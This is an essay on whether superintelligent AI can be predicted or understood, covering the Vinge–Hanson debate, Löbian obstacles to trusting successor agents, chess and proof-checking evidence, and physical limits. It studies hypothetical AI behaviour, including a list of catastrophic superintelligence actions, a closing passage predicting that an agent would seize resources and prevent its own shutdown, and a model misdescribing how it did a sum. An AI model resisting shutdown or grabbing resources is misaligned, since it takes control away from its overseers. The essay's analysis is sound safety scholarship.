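| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score per game | Weaker player's expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |

Kasparov's chess rating in 1997 was about 2,800, and a good club player might have a rating of 2,000. A spectator who barely knows the rules can look up both numbers and bet heavily on Kasparov to win, but she will still often fail to predict his next move. Even if she guessed 40% of his moves correctly, her chance of predicting all 40 of his moves in a 40-move game would be about one in 8 quadrillion.

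If Kasparov got even better, a forecaster would probably guess fewer of his moves but be surer that he would win. *Vingean uncertainty* uses its title to mean this lower confidence about a smarter agent's exact actions combined with higher confidence about their final outcome. Vinge's own later wording also allows for forecasts of results. In the 1998 discussion between Finney and colleagues, he described the progress that superhuman intelligence would bring as "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

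Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) uses a game between Kasparov and "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster, to explain what it means for a spectator to believe Kasparov is brilliant when she guesses his moves so poorly. In any position, she can only guess the move that looks best to her, so she makes the same guess for both players. Her belief affects only her forecast of the result. If Mr. G's rating were 2,600, she should expect Kasparov to score about 0.76.

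*Vingean uncertainty* takes this further with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that the spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. If she knows nothing about chess and gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, RandomBlue is equally likely to play any of them. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, its search has probably found something she overlooked, whereas such a move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

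A commenter in *SEQ RERUN: Belief in Intelligence* objected that being able to predict an outcome but not the steps leading to it has nothing to do with intelligence. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, yet 1,000 tosses will almost certainly give between 450 and 550 heads. The commenter is right that unpredictable steps are no sign of intelligence. But replacing the coin with any other device that has the same odds leaves the forecast unchanged, while replacing Deep Blue with RandomBlue reverses the forecast of who wins. The forecast about Deep Blue depends on knowing that it chooses moves because they lead to a win.

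### What the forecaster has to know

The spectator relies on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve and that it is competent enough to overcome any obstacles.

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win both of its matches against Kasparov, but knowing its goal did little to help predict the results because the two sides were close in strength. An earlier version lost 4–2 in 1996, and the improved one won 3½–2½ in 1997.

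Predicting what a highly capable agent will bring about requires knowing its goal, and a mistake about the goal can be worse than having no forecast. In one variant of chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. Suppose a program pursues this aim while a spectator thinks it is trying to win an ordinary game. She will expect it to win and be wrong nearly every time, and the stronger the program is, the more reliably she will be wrong.

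Chess is an unusually easy case for predicting a more intelligent agent because the rules never change, the programmers write down the goal, and past games show how good each player is. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock over the board. In the real world, nobody has a complete list of the actions an agent could take.

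*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. An evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. Someone who knew the goal and trusted the algorithm would have correctly predicted an oscillating signal, but would probably have been wrong about its source. The algorithm was far less intelligent than its designers, so an agent can be unpredictable without being smarter than the people watching it.

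Chess also has no side effects that matter, since a win counts the same whichever pieces are left. But if somebody told a superintelligence to eliminate malaria, a forecaster who knew the goal could predict that malaria would disappear, but not whether the method would be a vaccine, the extinction of several mosquito species or the death of everyone who could catch the disease. Most people would care more about the method than about whether the goal was met. Under Vingean uncertainty, a forecaster can therefore be confident that the goal will be met, but much less confident about anything the goal leaves out.

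The goals of today's AI systems are harder to know than those of Deep Blue, whose engineers wrote the rules it used to score positions. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, and they cannot simply read its goals from those numbers.

### When the goal is unknown

People may be able to recognise good design without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. Engineers could guess from its metal pipes that the builders wanted something that would keep its shape, and from its superconducting cables that they wanted to move electricity efficiently. The engineers could conclude that the machine served some purpose without knowing which. This reasoning works for intermediate aims that many different agents would share, but it is little help in predicting what an agent will do once it has the energy and materials.

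A forecaster might also study the people who build the machine. In a 1998 comment quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), Nick Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence could make the world conform to its values, and that its creators could influence those values. A forecaster could then list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and predict that the world will settle into a state that fits one of them. This is easier than predicting a superhuman mind directly, but it works only if the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend, which Soares and Fallenstein treat as an unsolved problem.

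Forecasts of this kind also assume that a superintelligence will pursue some stable goal. A standard argument for this is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. If it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap until it has the fruit it started with and less money. Competent agents should avoid such losses, the argument goes, so they will act as if they were maximising the expected value of a single consistent goal. Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that this reasoning fails. If he is right, a forecaster can't infer a single goal from a system's competence alone and needs evidence about that particular system.

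In the 1998 discussion, Hal Finney pointed out that insects predict people in the few ways that matter to them. Butterflies fly away from large animals, including people, and so escape some that would catch them. Lice and cockroaches have thrived among humans without any idea of what people think about. People often conclude that humans could predict nothing about a superintelligence because they would be to it as insects are to humans, but Finney's examples make that comparison more hopeful.

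His example weakens the claim that nothing is predictable, but it is only slightly reassuring. Insects evolved these responses over an enormous number of generations, and the responses fail when people do something new. Moths, for example, have no useful response to electric lamps. Humans would have no such evolutionary history with the first superintelligence.

### Trusting a successor

An AI system that designs a smarter one may face this problem too. What happens afterwards depends on how well the first system judges its successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, calls this kind of reasoning about a smarter agent Vingean reflection. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* (2015) explains that the first system has to reason about its successor abstractly, because a system that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart.

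Soares and Fallenstein compare verifying a drone with verifying an artificial general that runs an entire war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general is a different problem because nobody can go through all its possible plans in advance. The verifier needs to establish something like "whatever the general decides to do, it will not attack civilians" without knowing what it will decide.

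MIRI's researchers studied this problem in systems that rely on formal proofs. They did not expect real AI systems to prove everything they do, but people already use formal methods when they need great confidence in software, such as autopilots. The usual theory of rational choice was a poor starting point because its ideal agent can work out all the consequences of its beliefs, including what its successor would do.

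Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a system with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests better actions. The system carries out a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the suggestion is at least as good as the default. Suppose this system considers handing over to a smarter successor that follows the same rule. Trouble then arises in five steps:

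1. The system cannot list the successor's future actions, so it argues in general terms. Every action will be either the safe default or something that the successor has proved to be at least as good.
2. To conclude that the successor is safe, the system has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Both use the same proof system, which may be called T. The first system therefore has to prove, using T, that T proves only true statements.
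4. For the statement "0 = 1", this would mean proving that T never leads to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent proof system of this kind can prove its own consistency.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, extends this to every other statement. If T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true", then T can already prove X. A system that had this trust in T for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that a disastrous change is safe.

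The system has either too little trust to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, or so much that it can approve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" refers to a design that each generation passes on to the next, like a repeating pattern of tiles. People outside the system who already believe that T proves only truths can follow steps 1 and 2 and conclude that the successor is safe, but the system cannot reach that conclusion from inside T.

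Fallenstein and Soares show the danger of too much trust with a puzzle they call the procrastination paradox. A machine's only goal is that somebody presses a button, no matter when. It considers waiting one turn. On the next turn it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting seems safe. But the situation on the next turn is the same, so the machine waits again and never presses the button. A machine that reasons with standard mathematics presses the button now, but only because it cannot prove that its later self is trustworthy.

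### What the researchers solved

One partial solution uses a descending series of proof systems. Each can prove that the one below it is trustworthy because it includes that as an extra assumption. An agent that starts at level seven can approve a successor at level six, which can approve one at level five, and so on until no levels remain after seven rewrites.

A better solution uses an endless series of proof systems, each of which accepts what the next one up proves, but only for certain statements. These include "the AI does not destroy the world before time t", for every t, provided that somebody could check each case by calculation. Such a system can justify any number of rewrites. It can guarantee that something bad never happens, or that something good happens by a deadline. It can't in general guarantee that something good eventually happens with no deadline, which was the machine's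 goal in the button puzzle.

Real AI systems will mostly reason with probabilities, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025), sketching proofs that certain agents would have no reason to change how they make decisions. In their most relevant result, the agent does not know which actions it will later take, only that it will choose them by the same rule it uses now.

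Demski and colleagues make demanding assumptions, as they admit. Each act of self-modification may change only one future response. The agent must also estimate how good its later choice will be before knowing what that choice is, and the estimate must be accurate or too optimistic. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move without knowing the move, and concede that this assumption almost violates the principle they set out to respect. Their agent also remains content with its current design, which is easier than judging a much smarter one. Using probabilities does not remove every danger either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, designed to get around the Löbian obstacle, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

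The obstacle may matter less in practice. Engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs even though no method works for every program. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each change. If people keep control of the program that checks the proofs, that program does not have to prove its own reliability. It is still difficult to state what the proofs should establish. A rule like "never harm anyone" is harder to write in a formal language than a one-gigabyte limit on memory.

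An AI system that cannot trust a smarter successor might decide not to build one. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the usual reasons for people to fear more capable AI also apply to an AI considering self-improvement. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. This could slow an intelligence explosion, but only if the AI can influence the decision, because companies that want better models can keep training them whether or not the current ones would approve.

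### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to have proved that superintelligence is unpredictable. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of an intelligent system, even if they know its ultimate goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so he concludes that nobody can predict its decisions. He repeated the definition and the proof a year later in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

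This proof is the Deep Blue argument applied to every domain at once, and it has the same gap. At most, it shows that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. The theorem would hold even if people foresaw every decision but one. The proof doesn't show how many decisions would surprise people, or whether those decisions would matter.

Yampolskiy concedes that people can do better than random guessing, and that the developers of game-playing systems knew their programs would try to win. He also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, nobody can find the exact state of every cell without running the whole process, but a simpler model can still predict the large-scale pattern.

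As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. That may be right for individual actions, but under the Elo formula, results become more predictable as the rating gap grows. The stronger player is quite likely to lose when the gap is 200 points and very unlikely to lose when it is 800.

Yampolskiy ends with the stronger conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but his proof does not establish this. A bank's software can refuse every withdrawal that exceeds the customer's balance even though no programmer can predict who will withdraw what. Ruling out a harmful action does not require predicting which of the permitted actions a system will take. With superintelligence, the difficulty is knowing which actions to rule out and making sure the restriction holds. Complete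 safety may well be impossible, as it is for aircraft and medicines, but his thesis about exact prediction adds little support for that claim.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who knew the content of a future discovery would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicted its invention would have had to explain what a wheel was, and would have invented it by doing so.

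Popper's argument does not depend on a difference in intelligence. It applies to someone living just before superintelligence arrives, but it applies equally to a physicist in 1900, who could not have foreseen relativity. Popper thought it held for any predictor, human or machine, so a superintelligence could not foresee its own later discoveries either. The argument therefore cannot show that the arrival of superintelligence would be a special barrier to prediction.

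It also leaves room for many forecasts. Popper himself allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, as in economics. In 1975, chip engineers could reasonably expect chips to hold far more transistors twenty years later without yet knowing how to make them, much as the spectator can predict the result of Kasparov's game without knowing his moves.

Superintelligence could make forecasting harder by speeding up discovery. If new knowledge arrived ten times as fast, a ten-year forecast would be subject to as many unforeseen discoveries as a hundred-year forecast is now. Popper's argument would support the mild form of the unpredictability claim only if superintelligence did speed up discovery in this way.

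## Understanding a more intelligent mind

Predicting a mind, understanding it and checking its results are separate abilities, and people often have one without the others. Sailors predicted the tides for centuries before Isaac Newton explained them by the pull of the Moon and the Sun. People understand how dice work, but nobody can predict the next throw.

Checking can be the easiest of the three. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed a meeting of American mathematicians that 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. His audience could confirm this by following the multiplication on the blackboard. Cole had reportedly spent his Sundays for three years finding the two factors, and the multiplication didn't show how he had found them.

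Vingean uncertainty is the difficulty of predicting a smarter agent's exact actions. Vinge also claimed that people could not understand superhuman minds, which is harder to test because "understand" is vague. One workable standard is that someone understands an idea if they can explain why it works and apply it to a problem they have not seen before.

### The goldfish

In 1993, Vinge expected the singularity to be "a great surprise and a greater unknown". He compared people among superhumans to goldfish among people. In Robin Hanson's summary of this view, people would be "permanently clueless" about the superhuman world.

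A goldfish can learn that a person beside the tank usually means food, so it can make some predictions. But it doesn't know that the person leaves the house every morning to earn a salary, and no teacher could explain to it what a salary is. A two-year-old doesn't know what a salary is either, but will in ten years. Vinge's analogy therefore requires a permanent gap, one that no amount of time or teaching can close.

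The analogy also assumes that minds can be ranked by general intelligence, and that those well below a given mind cannot understand it. Animals do not fit this ranking neatly. In 2002, Brian Hare and colleagues reported that dogs were better than chimpanzees at using a human's pointing to find hidden food, although chimpanzees do better on many other tests of reasoning. Dogs descend from animals that lived with people for thousands of years. A mind's ability to understand another seems to depend partly on what it is adapted to notice, not only on its general intelligence.

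Nick Bostrom distinguished one kind of ignorance that the goldfish comparison illustrates better, which is not knowing what superhumans' experiences are like. People might know that superhumans had filled a region of space with the most blissful experiences possible and still have no sense of how those experiences felt. He thought people could be as ignorant as goldfish in this respect and still predict a good deal about how superhumans think and behave.

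Hal Finney tried to repair the analogy with his example of insects, which predict people in the few ways that matter to them. He doubted that insects understand anything, so their failure to understand humans means little. He asked instead whether their built-in model of the world handles humans as well as it handles everything else. This tests prediction and has little bearing on Vinge's claim about understanding, because a louse understands its host no better than a goldfish understands its owner.

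### Hanson's argument from general reasoning

Hanson denied that the goldfish's trouble has anything to do with its distance below humans. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything.
2. Humans have language and general reasoning, which can express a vast range of ideas and follow any calculation.
3. Humans can therefore grasp whatever somebody can explain in enough detail, though perhaps slowly.
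4. Where an idea is too complex for one person, a group can grasp it.

His evidence for a sharp line between general and limited systems was that even a rather stupid computer of the 1990s could take in almost anything a programmer spelled out for it, while an animal with far more impressive skills could not.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, Hanson (1998) also argued that people can use the many concepts from psychology, neuroscience and AI research to imagine a whole "zoo" of possible minds. For superhumans to be truly incomprehensible, these concepts would have to miss the most important features of a mind, and the world would have to start producing unimaginable minds before it had produced many of the imaginable ones. Both could happen, but they are more specific claims than the belief that future minds will be very clever. Hanson himself thought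 that "given enough of us and enough time", people can understand just about anything important, though he conceded that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

Step 3 is the weakest because following a calculation is different from understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who answers questions written in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rule book. The man carries out every step correctly without understanding a word. People dispute what this shows about computers, but it does show that a human can execute a process without grasping what it is for. If a superintelligence produced a billion-step argument, a patient person could in principle confirm each step and still not understand the argument.

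Time is another difficulty. *The Singularity*, a message from the same mailing list, compares humans studying a greater mind to an old 8086 processor trying to break codes that a much later chip changes every day. The old chip would eventually break each code, but only after it had been replaced. The message still counts this as understanding, and in principle it is. But if a superintelligence revised its plans every week and experts needed a year to work out each version, they would always be about fifty versions behind. Their understanding would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to let the current plan go ahead.

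The same message distinguishes between being unable to predict what will happen and being unable to imagine the possibilities. Nobody in 1798 could have predicted 1898, but Benjamin Franklin had already imagined something like cryonics. He wrote in 1773 that he would like to be preserved in a cask of Madeira and revived a century later to see how America had turned out. Vinge's strong claim has to mean that people lack even this sort of imagination about superhumans.

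People can understand more together than any of them could alone. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, rests on tens of thousands of journal pages by about a hundred mathematicians. Hardly anyone has read all of it, but specialists know the parts and how they fit together. They can do this because the proof divides into pieces that one person can understand. If a superhuman idea required somebody to hold a thousand interacting things in mind at once, adding more people would not obviously help.

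### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only points that made him intuitively disagree. He added, with an apology, that several of these points assumed superhumans would resemble distributed systems, in which many linked computers share the work. According to Hanson's answer, Vinge also expected "styles of cognition" radically different from human ones.

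Vinge gives the clearest picture of what he had in mind in a short essay that he wrote for a 1996 science fiction convention and attached to his reply. He imagines a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. The boundaries between nodes keep shifting. A very large mind forms to work on an extremely complex problem, then breaks up into smaller minds, some perhaps no bigger than a person's, when that is more efficient. Nodes compete, but the losers survive and keep taking part.

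People usually explain behaviour by saying what somebody wanted and believed. If the mind that made a decision on Monday had dissolved into forty others by Tuesday, it would be hard to say whose wants and beliefs explained the decision. This is a real obstacle to understanding, but Vinge's comparisons to bacteria and companies make it look smaller, since biologists and economists understand both tolerably well. Bacteria trade genes across what people call species, and companies merge and split while their knowledge carries on.

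Vinge nevertheless kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable. He defended the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable, calling it "still very credible." Hanson had little objection to that wording and turned to timing. He wrote that most people would accept that their descendants might be unimaginable in a billion years, whereas Vinge thought this likely within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

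The stronger word appears again in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, where Stewart Brand summarises a later talk in which Vinge described a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable".

Vinge also told Hanson that a more level-headed view had grown more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. In that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, including much of what people call creativity, and the conscious part works with whatever the rest supplies. A superhuman could be built the same way, with a modest decision-maker on top of an enormously more capable organisation. It would seem much like a human with extraordinarily good "intuition".

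People could communicate with such a superhuman more easily than a goldfish can with its owner, but they might find it no easier to learn from. A person recognises a friend's face at once but can't explain how, and the superhuman might be equally unable to explain how it found a cure for a disease.

Today's AI systems already show something similar on a small scale. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another determined that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That method is a correct way to add, but it wasn't the one the model had used.

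The researchers found the real mechanism without relying on the model's explanation, which supports Hanson's view. But the task was a two-digit sum, and they reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Vinge expected engineers to get used to depending on systems they did not fully understand. He thought that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms, and that people would trust them with lives, as they had always trusted animals. A shepherd can rely on a dog for years without knowing how dogs think, but can check the dog's work by looking at whether the sheep are in the pen. People may not be able to check the work of a more intelligent mind so easily.

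### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Chess allows a more direct test, because programs have been far stronger than any human for years and a player's understanding shows in their moves. In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games.

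AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers before evaluating it. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the lines of play AlphaZero preferred than along the lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. They also discarded concepts that human games already reflected well.

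Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they studied the moves and lines AlphaZero had chosen, without any explanation in words, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the final puzzles than in the first set.

These players would have almost no chance of beating AlphaZero in a match. Despite this enormous gap in playing strength, they could understand some of the program's ideas, which is hard to reconcile with the goldfish comparison. The fresh puzzles matter most because players cannot solve them by remembering answers.

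The result is still modest. Four players are too few to show whether they learned the concepts or just benefited from ordinary practice with unusual puzzles. Choosing the right move also doesn't show that a player can explain why it is right. The first filter removed every concept that the student program could not learn, so the grandmasters never saw the concepts they were most likely to find too difficult.

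Go provides evidence from many more people. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed about 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. Players' decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and they also tried more new moves. Some of this may be memorisation, but the new moves suggest that players learned more than which moves to copy.

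In chess endgames, people have learned to understand some of what computers found, but some of it they can only check. For more than a century, players generally believed that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops. In 1983, the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated every such position and found that the bishops usually win, though it can take up to 66 moves. The grandmaster John Nunn later studied computer tables of this sort and wrote books that taught players what he had found. But tables for seven pieces contain wins that take more than 500 moves of perfect play. Grandmasters can use the tables to confirm that each move is correct, but they see no plan in long stretches of the play.

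The table stores the result of an exhaustive search, not a deep idea that people are too limited to grasp, so those 500 moves don't support Vinge's view. There may be no shorter explanation of why the win works, in which case a superintelligence might have to look it up too.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

The difference between checking a result and understanding it is clearer in mathematics than in chess. Suppose somebody wants to colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers like 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, are all the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility took up about 200 terabytes. A program can check it, but a person reading 20 characters a second would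 need about 300,000 years, roughly as long as the human species has existed. Nobody knows of any reason why the limit should be 7,825.

People have been able to understand other machine proofs. In the 1930s, the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. Good mathematicians failed to answer the question for sixty years. In 1996, a program written by William McCune found a proof that they are, after searching for about eight days. The proof was hard to follow, but two years later Bernd Dahn published a reworked version for human readers.

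Many mathematicians now write proofs in Lean, a computer language in which each step is explicit enough for a small program to check. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a fault in the checker. People can therefore check a machine's proof even if nobody understands it, but someone still has to understand the question and make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for non-negative whole numbers, so a careless author could prove a true statement that differs from the theorem in the title.

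In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. With a Lean proof, mathematicians can be confident of a result on the day it appears, long before anyone understands the argument.

How much of such work people can absorb depends partly on volume. If one expert needed two weeks to absorb each manuscript, the whole set would take about 28 years, but a hundred experts could divide it and finish in under four months, which is Hanson's point about groups. If a system produced that many manuscripts every day, however, about 10,000 experts would have to read full-time to keep up. Vinge's milder claim could come true in this way, with most of the arguments going unread even if people could learn any one of them.

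Formal checking can also lead to understanding. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help verifying a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he was not completely sure of it. A group led by Johan Commelin finished the Lean version in July 2022. Well before then, Scholze reported that he had learned from the work what made his proof succeed. He and the group were all human and could ask one another questions, but a superintelligence willing to answer questions might be an even better teacher.

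### What would favour each side

Vinge's strong claim would be supported if a machine showed that it understood an idea by using it to solve new problems quickly, but experts still couldn't learn the idea after years of patient teaching. Hanson's view would be supported if people kept learning such ideas in a reasonable time as the systems became more capable. Verified results that nobody has absorbed would not be enough to support Vinge's claim, because the results might have no short explanation, or people might not have got round to studying them.

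Asking people whether they understand something is a poor way to measure their understanding. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how each one works. Most lowered their ratings after trying. A fluent explanation from a superhuman teacher could easily produce the same false confidence, so any fair test has to end with new problems, as the chess study did.

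Researchers could repeat that study with a series of stronger chess programs, giving the grandmasters the same number of hours each time and training weaker programs on the same examples. If the grandmasters kept improving about as much as before, that would support Hanson's view. If they stopped improving while the weaker programs kept learning, that would suggest that some chess ideas can be taught to programs but not to people.

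## What can be predicted about a world with superintelligence

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's paper, the physicist Michael Nielsen proposed that an event is predictable to the extent that people can justify giving unequal probabilities to its possible outcomes. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would. By this standard, the strong unpredictability claim means that once superintelligence exists, people have no good reason to think any outcome more likely than any other.

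Nielsen thought that Vinge's conclusion depended on three hypotheses. The Dominant AI Hypothesis is that within a few decades machines will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered. The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis is that people can make no predictions past that point. The Defeatist Hypothesis is that new technology will then make possible whatever physics allows, so prediction is pointless. Nielsen doubted the first because very intelligent beings may not care to run other people's lives, and he gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. If the machines settled in some niche that people barely use, much of human life would stay about as predictable as it is now. He found the other two hypotheses far too pessimistic. Even if machines can eventually do anything physics allows, people still have a great deal to learn about what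 is physically possible.

### Can anyone defend a probability?

Two months earlier, on the Extropians' mailing list, Dan Clemmensen had claimed that nobody can assign a probability to any action a superintelligence might take, unless physics rules the action out. Hanson answered that, taken literally, this was plainly false. Clemmensen agreed, since anyone can pick a number between 0 and 1. What he meant was that he could think of "no reasonable way to defend any particular choice". He listed seven motives, each with an action that might follow from it:

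- It wants to become more intelligent quickly, so it turns the solar system into a computer.
- It wants intellectual diversity, so it uploads everybody by force and evolves the copies.
- It wants long-term power, so it sends self-copying probes in all directions.
- It wants to die, so it shuts itself down.
- It decides that superintelligences are bad, so it destroys itself and humankind.
- It wants to see the end of the universe soon, so it accelerates until time slows down for it.
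- It decides that humankind is wonderful as it is, so it hides and suppresses all rivals.

Hanson asked whether somebody in 1898 could have forecast the year 2098 as well as he could. He suggested comparing forecasts of how many descendants that person would have, how much they would weigh, how old they would be when they died and how far apart they would live. Somebody in 1898 would hardly have considered that descendants might be computer programs. A forecaster who gives that possibility a 10% chance instead of nearly none will do much better if it comes true, but worse if life in 2098 turns out to be ordinary. Clemmensen conceded the point but thought it deserved little credit, because it did nothing to refine "our uniform probability distribution" over what might happen afterwards.

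That phrase undermines his position. A uniform distribution is also a choice of probabilities that needs defending, because complete ignorance doesn't lead to one neutral set of numbers. If each of his seven cases is equally likely, the chance that the machine destroys itself is 2 in 7, or 29%. Splitting the third case into probes for nearby stars and probes for other galaxies, then weighting all eight cases equally, lowers the chance to 25%, although nobody has learned anything new.

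Clemmensen had a stronger case when he asked for evidence about the motives of superintelligences. Hanson had compared the question to the temperature of a black hole, which most people cannot calculate but experts can. Clemmensen replied that he could look that up and check it from first principles, whereas there are no experts on the psychology of superintelligences. Hanson answered that people can express only a tiny fraction of what they know as equations derived from first principles. He did not think knowledge of the future suddenly drops to nothing beyond some point, since people know more about 2098 than they did a century earlier and will probably know still more in ten years. Clemmensen thought a looser standard was dangerous because it had let whole societies agree on communism or Freudian psychology.

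Hanson is right that some probabilities are defensible, but Clemmensen's worry still applies to each forecast separately. A forecaster has to explain why one outcome is more likely than another, and there are at least four possible grounds: limits that apply to any mind, means that are useful for many goals, competition, and the intentions of whoever builds the machine.

### What physics and mathematics rule out

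Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Physicists have no evidence that either is possible, and they have good reasons to think neither is. We can therefore predict that nobody, however intelligent, will send a question to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, and get an answer in less than about eight and a half years.

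The speed of light would also constrain a fast mind within the solar system. Light needs about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth's surface, which would feel like about 18 hours to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. A signal from Mars takes at least three minutes, which would feel like nearly six years. A very fast superintelligence spread over such distances would have to let its parts decide many things separately, so it might behave more like a group than a single thinker.

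Nielsen also pointed out that people can find new limits without new physics. In 1982, two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. They used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s.

Nielsen's example from computer science is a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. The task is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Mathematicians have proved that, in the worst cases, the time an ordinary computer needs grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. The proof covers every possible program, including ones nobody has thought of, so greater intelligence cannot get around this limit. Nielsen extended the claim to quantum computers, where computer scientists expect it to hold but have not proved it.

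Suppose the time needed to solve a problem like this doubles with every extra symbol in its description. A computer a million times faster could then handle descriptions only about 20 symbols longer, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Vinge had suggested that after the singularity machines could reach any goal a human can state and objectively check, but he accepted that Nielsen had found good counterexamples.

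Forecasts of this kind depend on the physics being right and the calculation leaving nothing out. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could not have shone for more than some tens of millions of years. He was right to rely on the conservation of energy, but his list of energy sources was incomplete. He did not know about nuclear energy, which keeps the Sun shining for billions of years. A ban on faster-than-light signals is more like the conservation law than the list, so it is probably safer than most claims about what engineers will never do.

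A more practical weakness is that the limits rule out so little. The proof about circuits concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, but a machine may need only good answers to typical ones. Delivery companies plan short routes every day, although nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest. Nielsen admitted that such constraints are "arguably not so interesting" to people who want to know what will happen to governments and economies.

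### Different goals, similar means

The machine could hardly carry out most of Clemmensen's seven motives without energy and materials, or if somebody switched it off first, even though the motives look unrelated. A forecaster could therefore predict some of its early steps, such as securing those supplies and preventing a shutdown, without knowing which motive it has.

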